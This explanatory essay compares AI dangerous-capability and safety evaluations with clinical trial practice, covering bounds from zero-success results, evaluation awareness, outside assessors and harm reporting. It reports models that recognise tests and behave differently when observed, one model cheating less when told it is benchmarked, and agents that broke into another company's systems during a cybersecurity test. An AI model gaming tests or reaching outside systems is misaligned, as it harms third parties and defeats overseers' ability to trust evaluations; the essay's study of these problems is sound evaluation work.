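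In a phase 1 trial, researchers often raise the dose until the side effects become too severe, so they know roughly where to stop. AI evaluators have no similar limit. They can always try another prompt, another tool or another week of retraining, and no attempt would show that the next one will fail.

Most large trials measure how well a treatment works on average under planned conditions, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do. A toxicology study may be a better comparison than a phase 3 trial, because toxicologists give animals increasing doses until harm appears and then set the human limit well below that level.

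Evaluators can still report a dose–response curve, which shows how the score rises with effort. Suppose a team doubles its effort three times. If the scores are 20%, 27%, 30% and 31%, further work would probably add little. If they are 20%, 25%, 31% and 38%, the team stopped too early to claim it had found the limit. Even a plateau doesn't prove that the team has found the limit, because a new method could raise the score again.

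### What no success in 100 attempts shows

A company may report that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

The data are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds three times in 100. Someone who tried that model 50 times would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^50). For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this shortcut to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

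| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The attempts also have to be independent. If the company ran ten tasks ten times each, and the model always fails or always succeeds on a given task, the company has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses this reasoning to argue that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures and nearly useless for very rare ones. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts or to 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, she should still put the chance that the rate is 0.1% at about 44%.

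Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm rate is high enough. That is true but easily misread. In Kaur's example, the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. A model with the 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing either none or one is evidence for the 0.5% rate.

The 3% bound applies only to the prompts, tools and safeguards that the company used. It doesn't show what a more skilled team would achieve, even if the company adds more attempts with the same set-up. Trying one weak prompt 30,000 times, for example, would only give a very precise estimate of how often that prompt works.

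When a drug trial finds no difference between two treatments, the trial may have been unable to detect one. One remedy is to include a treatment that is known to work. Evaluators could similarly test their methods on a model that another team has already shown can do the task. Kaur calculates that if a method would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed benchmark to shift the odds as much between a bad-answer rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own rates.

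### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%. In all three families of commercial models, the newest did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the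 level of American models within months.

These figures may partly reflect how easy many tests are to spot. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for prompt format, the best open model's figure fell to 62%, where 50% is guessing. Models may also recognise a test only when asked.

Recognising a test can distort a model's result in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models respected warnings. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed this, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was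 about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were taking a test, but this did not significantly change their scores. Telling them what the test measured changed the scores substantially, and misinforming them about what it measured moved the scores the other way. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and the sample was only six models from one company.

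The LessWrong post found the opposite effect in Fable 5.2. In one test environment, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

People also behave differently when researchers watch them, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the term to AI. In clinical trials, researchers watch both groups, so much of the distortion cancels out when they compare the two. Many trials also keep patients from knowing which treatment they got. Most AI safety tests have no second group. The company compares one number with a threshold, so any distortion directly affects its decision.

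Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't solve this, because the new model may be better at recognising tests. Suppose both misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but the old one misbehaves in 9% of tests and the new one in 4%. The company would report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half.

Evaluators sometimes cannot conclude anything because the model seems to recognise the evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason, which was better than publishing a reassuring number.

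OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a model's awareness that it is being tested can make tests overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. More realistic tests help for a while, but according to Infobae, an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

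Two clinical practices remain useful for AI evaluation. Some trial teams ask patients at the end to guess which treatment they had, to see whether the blinding worked. Evaluators can similarly report how often a model mentioned being tested, while warning that a model may notice without mentioning it. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval because trials miss some harms. An AI company can likewise compare its test results with the model's behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did, and publish the differences.

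### Ethics boards, monitoring committees and harms

CONSORT works alongside other institutions. Before a trial, an ethics committee reviews the risks to participants. During a large trial, a data monitoring committee of independent experts reviews each group's results and can recommend stopping. A regulator receives the protocol and the full data, which is how Erick Turner's team could find the missing antidepressant trials. Sponsors must also report serious harms quickly. In the United States, they generally have 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

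| In a drug trial | In a test of a frontier model |
|---|---|
| An ethics committee reviews the plan | Usual for uplift studies, but a test of AI agents alone has no participants to protect |
| A monitoring committee sees the results as they come in | Outside assessors have begun to work inside some companies |
| A regulator sees all the data | The company largely decides what outsiders see |
| The sponsor must report serious harms by a deadline | STREAM has no criterion on harm that the test itself caused |

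The second row is changing fastest. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A monitoring committee in a drug trial sees the results for itself, so it doesn't depend on the sponsor's staff for them.

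The first and last rows matter because AI evaluations have harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Kumari reports that the agents had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it.

Clinical rules wouldn't have fitted this case neatly. CONSORT's items on harms concern the people in each group of a trial, and Hugging Face was not a participant. Applied to an agent test with outsiders included, though, the same discipline would require the evaluators to:

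- define in advance what counts as harm, including any unauthorised contact with outside systems
- check every run for it, and not only the runs that somebody complained about
- report the number of harmful runs and the total
- state who was affected, when the evaluators noticed, and when they told the people affected
- explain when and why they stopped the test.

Evaluators would need a stopping rule before they began. A drug trial may stop early if too many patients in one group die. Similarly, a team running AI agents could commit to stopping all of them the first time one reaches a system outside the test. An ethics committee's most useful question would be who besides the participants could be hurt, and somebody should ask evaluators this even when no people take part.

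### Other fields to learn from

**Psychological testing** is more like benchmarking than a clinical trial is, because it measures an ability instead of the effect of a treatment. Test makers keep their questions secret, write several equivalent versions and check whether scores predict performance outside the test. The randomised-trial guidelines already include construct validity, a concept from psychology, and warnings about tests that cover only part of an ability or reward something irrelevant, such as fluent writing. But psychologists can rely on regularities in people, such as the fact that someone who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always do simple sums. A model's abilities may be much less even.

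**Measurement science** concerns the instrument. Li and colleagues found that a prompt chosen because it detected evaluation awareness well in one model could do little better than chance on another. They also found that 11% of the variation in their scores for real conversations came from which model had written the replies. Measurement scientists would have several laboratories test the same model and compare their results before anyone set a threshold. But there is no agreed unit of dangerousness yet, so it is hard to say which laboratory is right when their results differ.

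Accident investigation starts from real failures, so it avoids unrealistic questions. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and built tests from the failures. It reports that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use, although nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. Investigators also look for several causes instead of one. In their "Swiss cheese" picture, an accident happens when the holes in several layers of protection line up. Gringras and Salahshoor use this picture to explain how a weak study of an old model becomes a headline about all AI. Accident investigation can't help with a catastrophe that has never happened and must not happen even once.

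Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and railways. The operator argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. Apollo's work at OpenAI is structured similarly. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would detect it. If a test is weak, a reader can see which claim it was supporting and whether other evidence supports that claim.

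A safety case suits frontier models better than a single trial with a single primary outcome, since no one test could settle whether a model is safe. Clinical discipline still applies to each piece of evidence, which needs a fixed outcome, a full account of the runs and an honest upper bound. The weakness of a safety case is that the people who want to operate the system usually write it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe.
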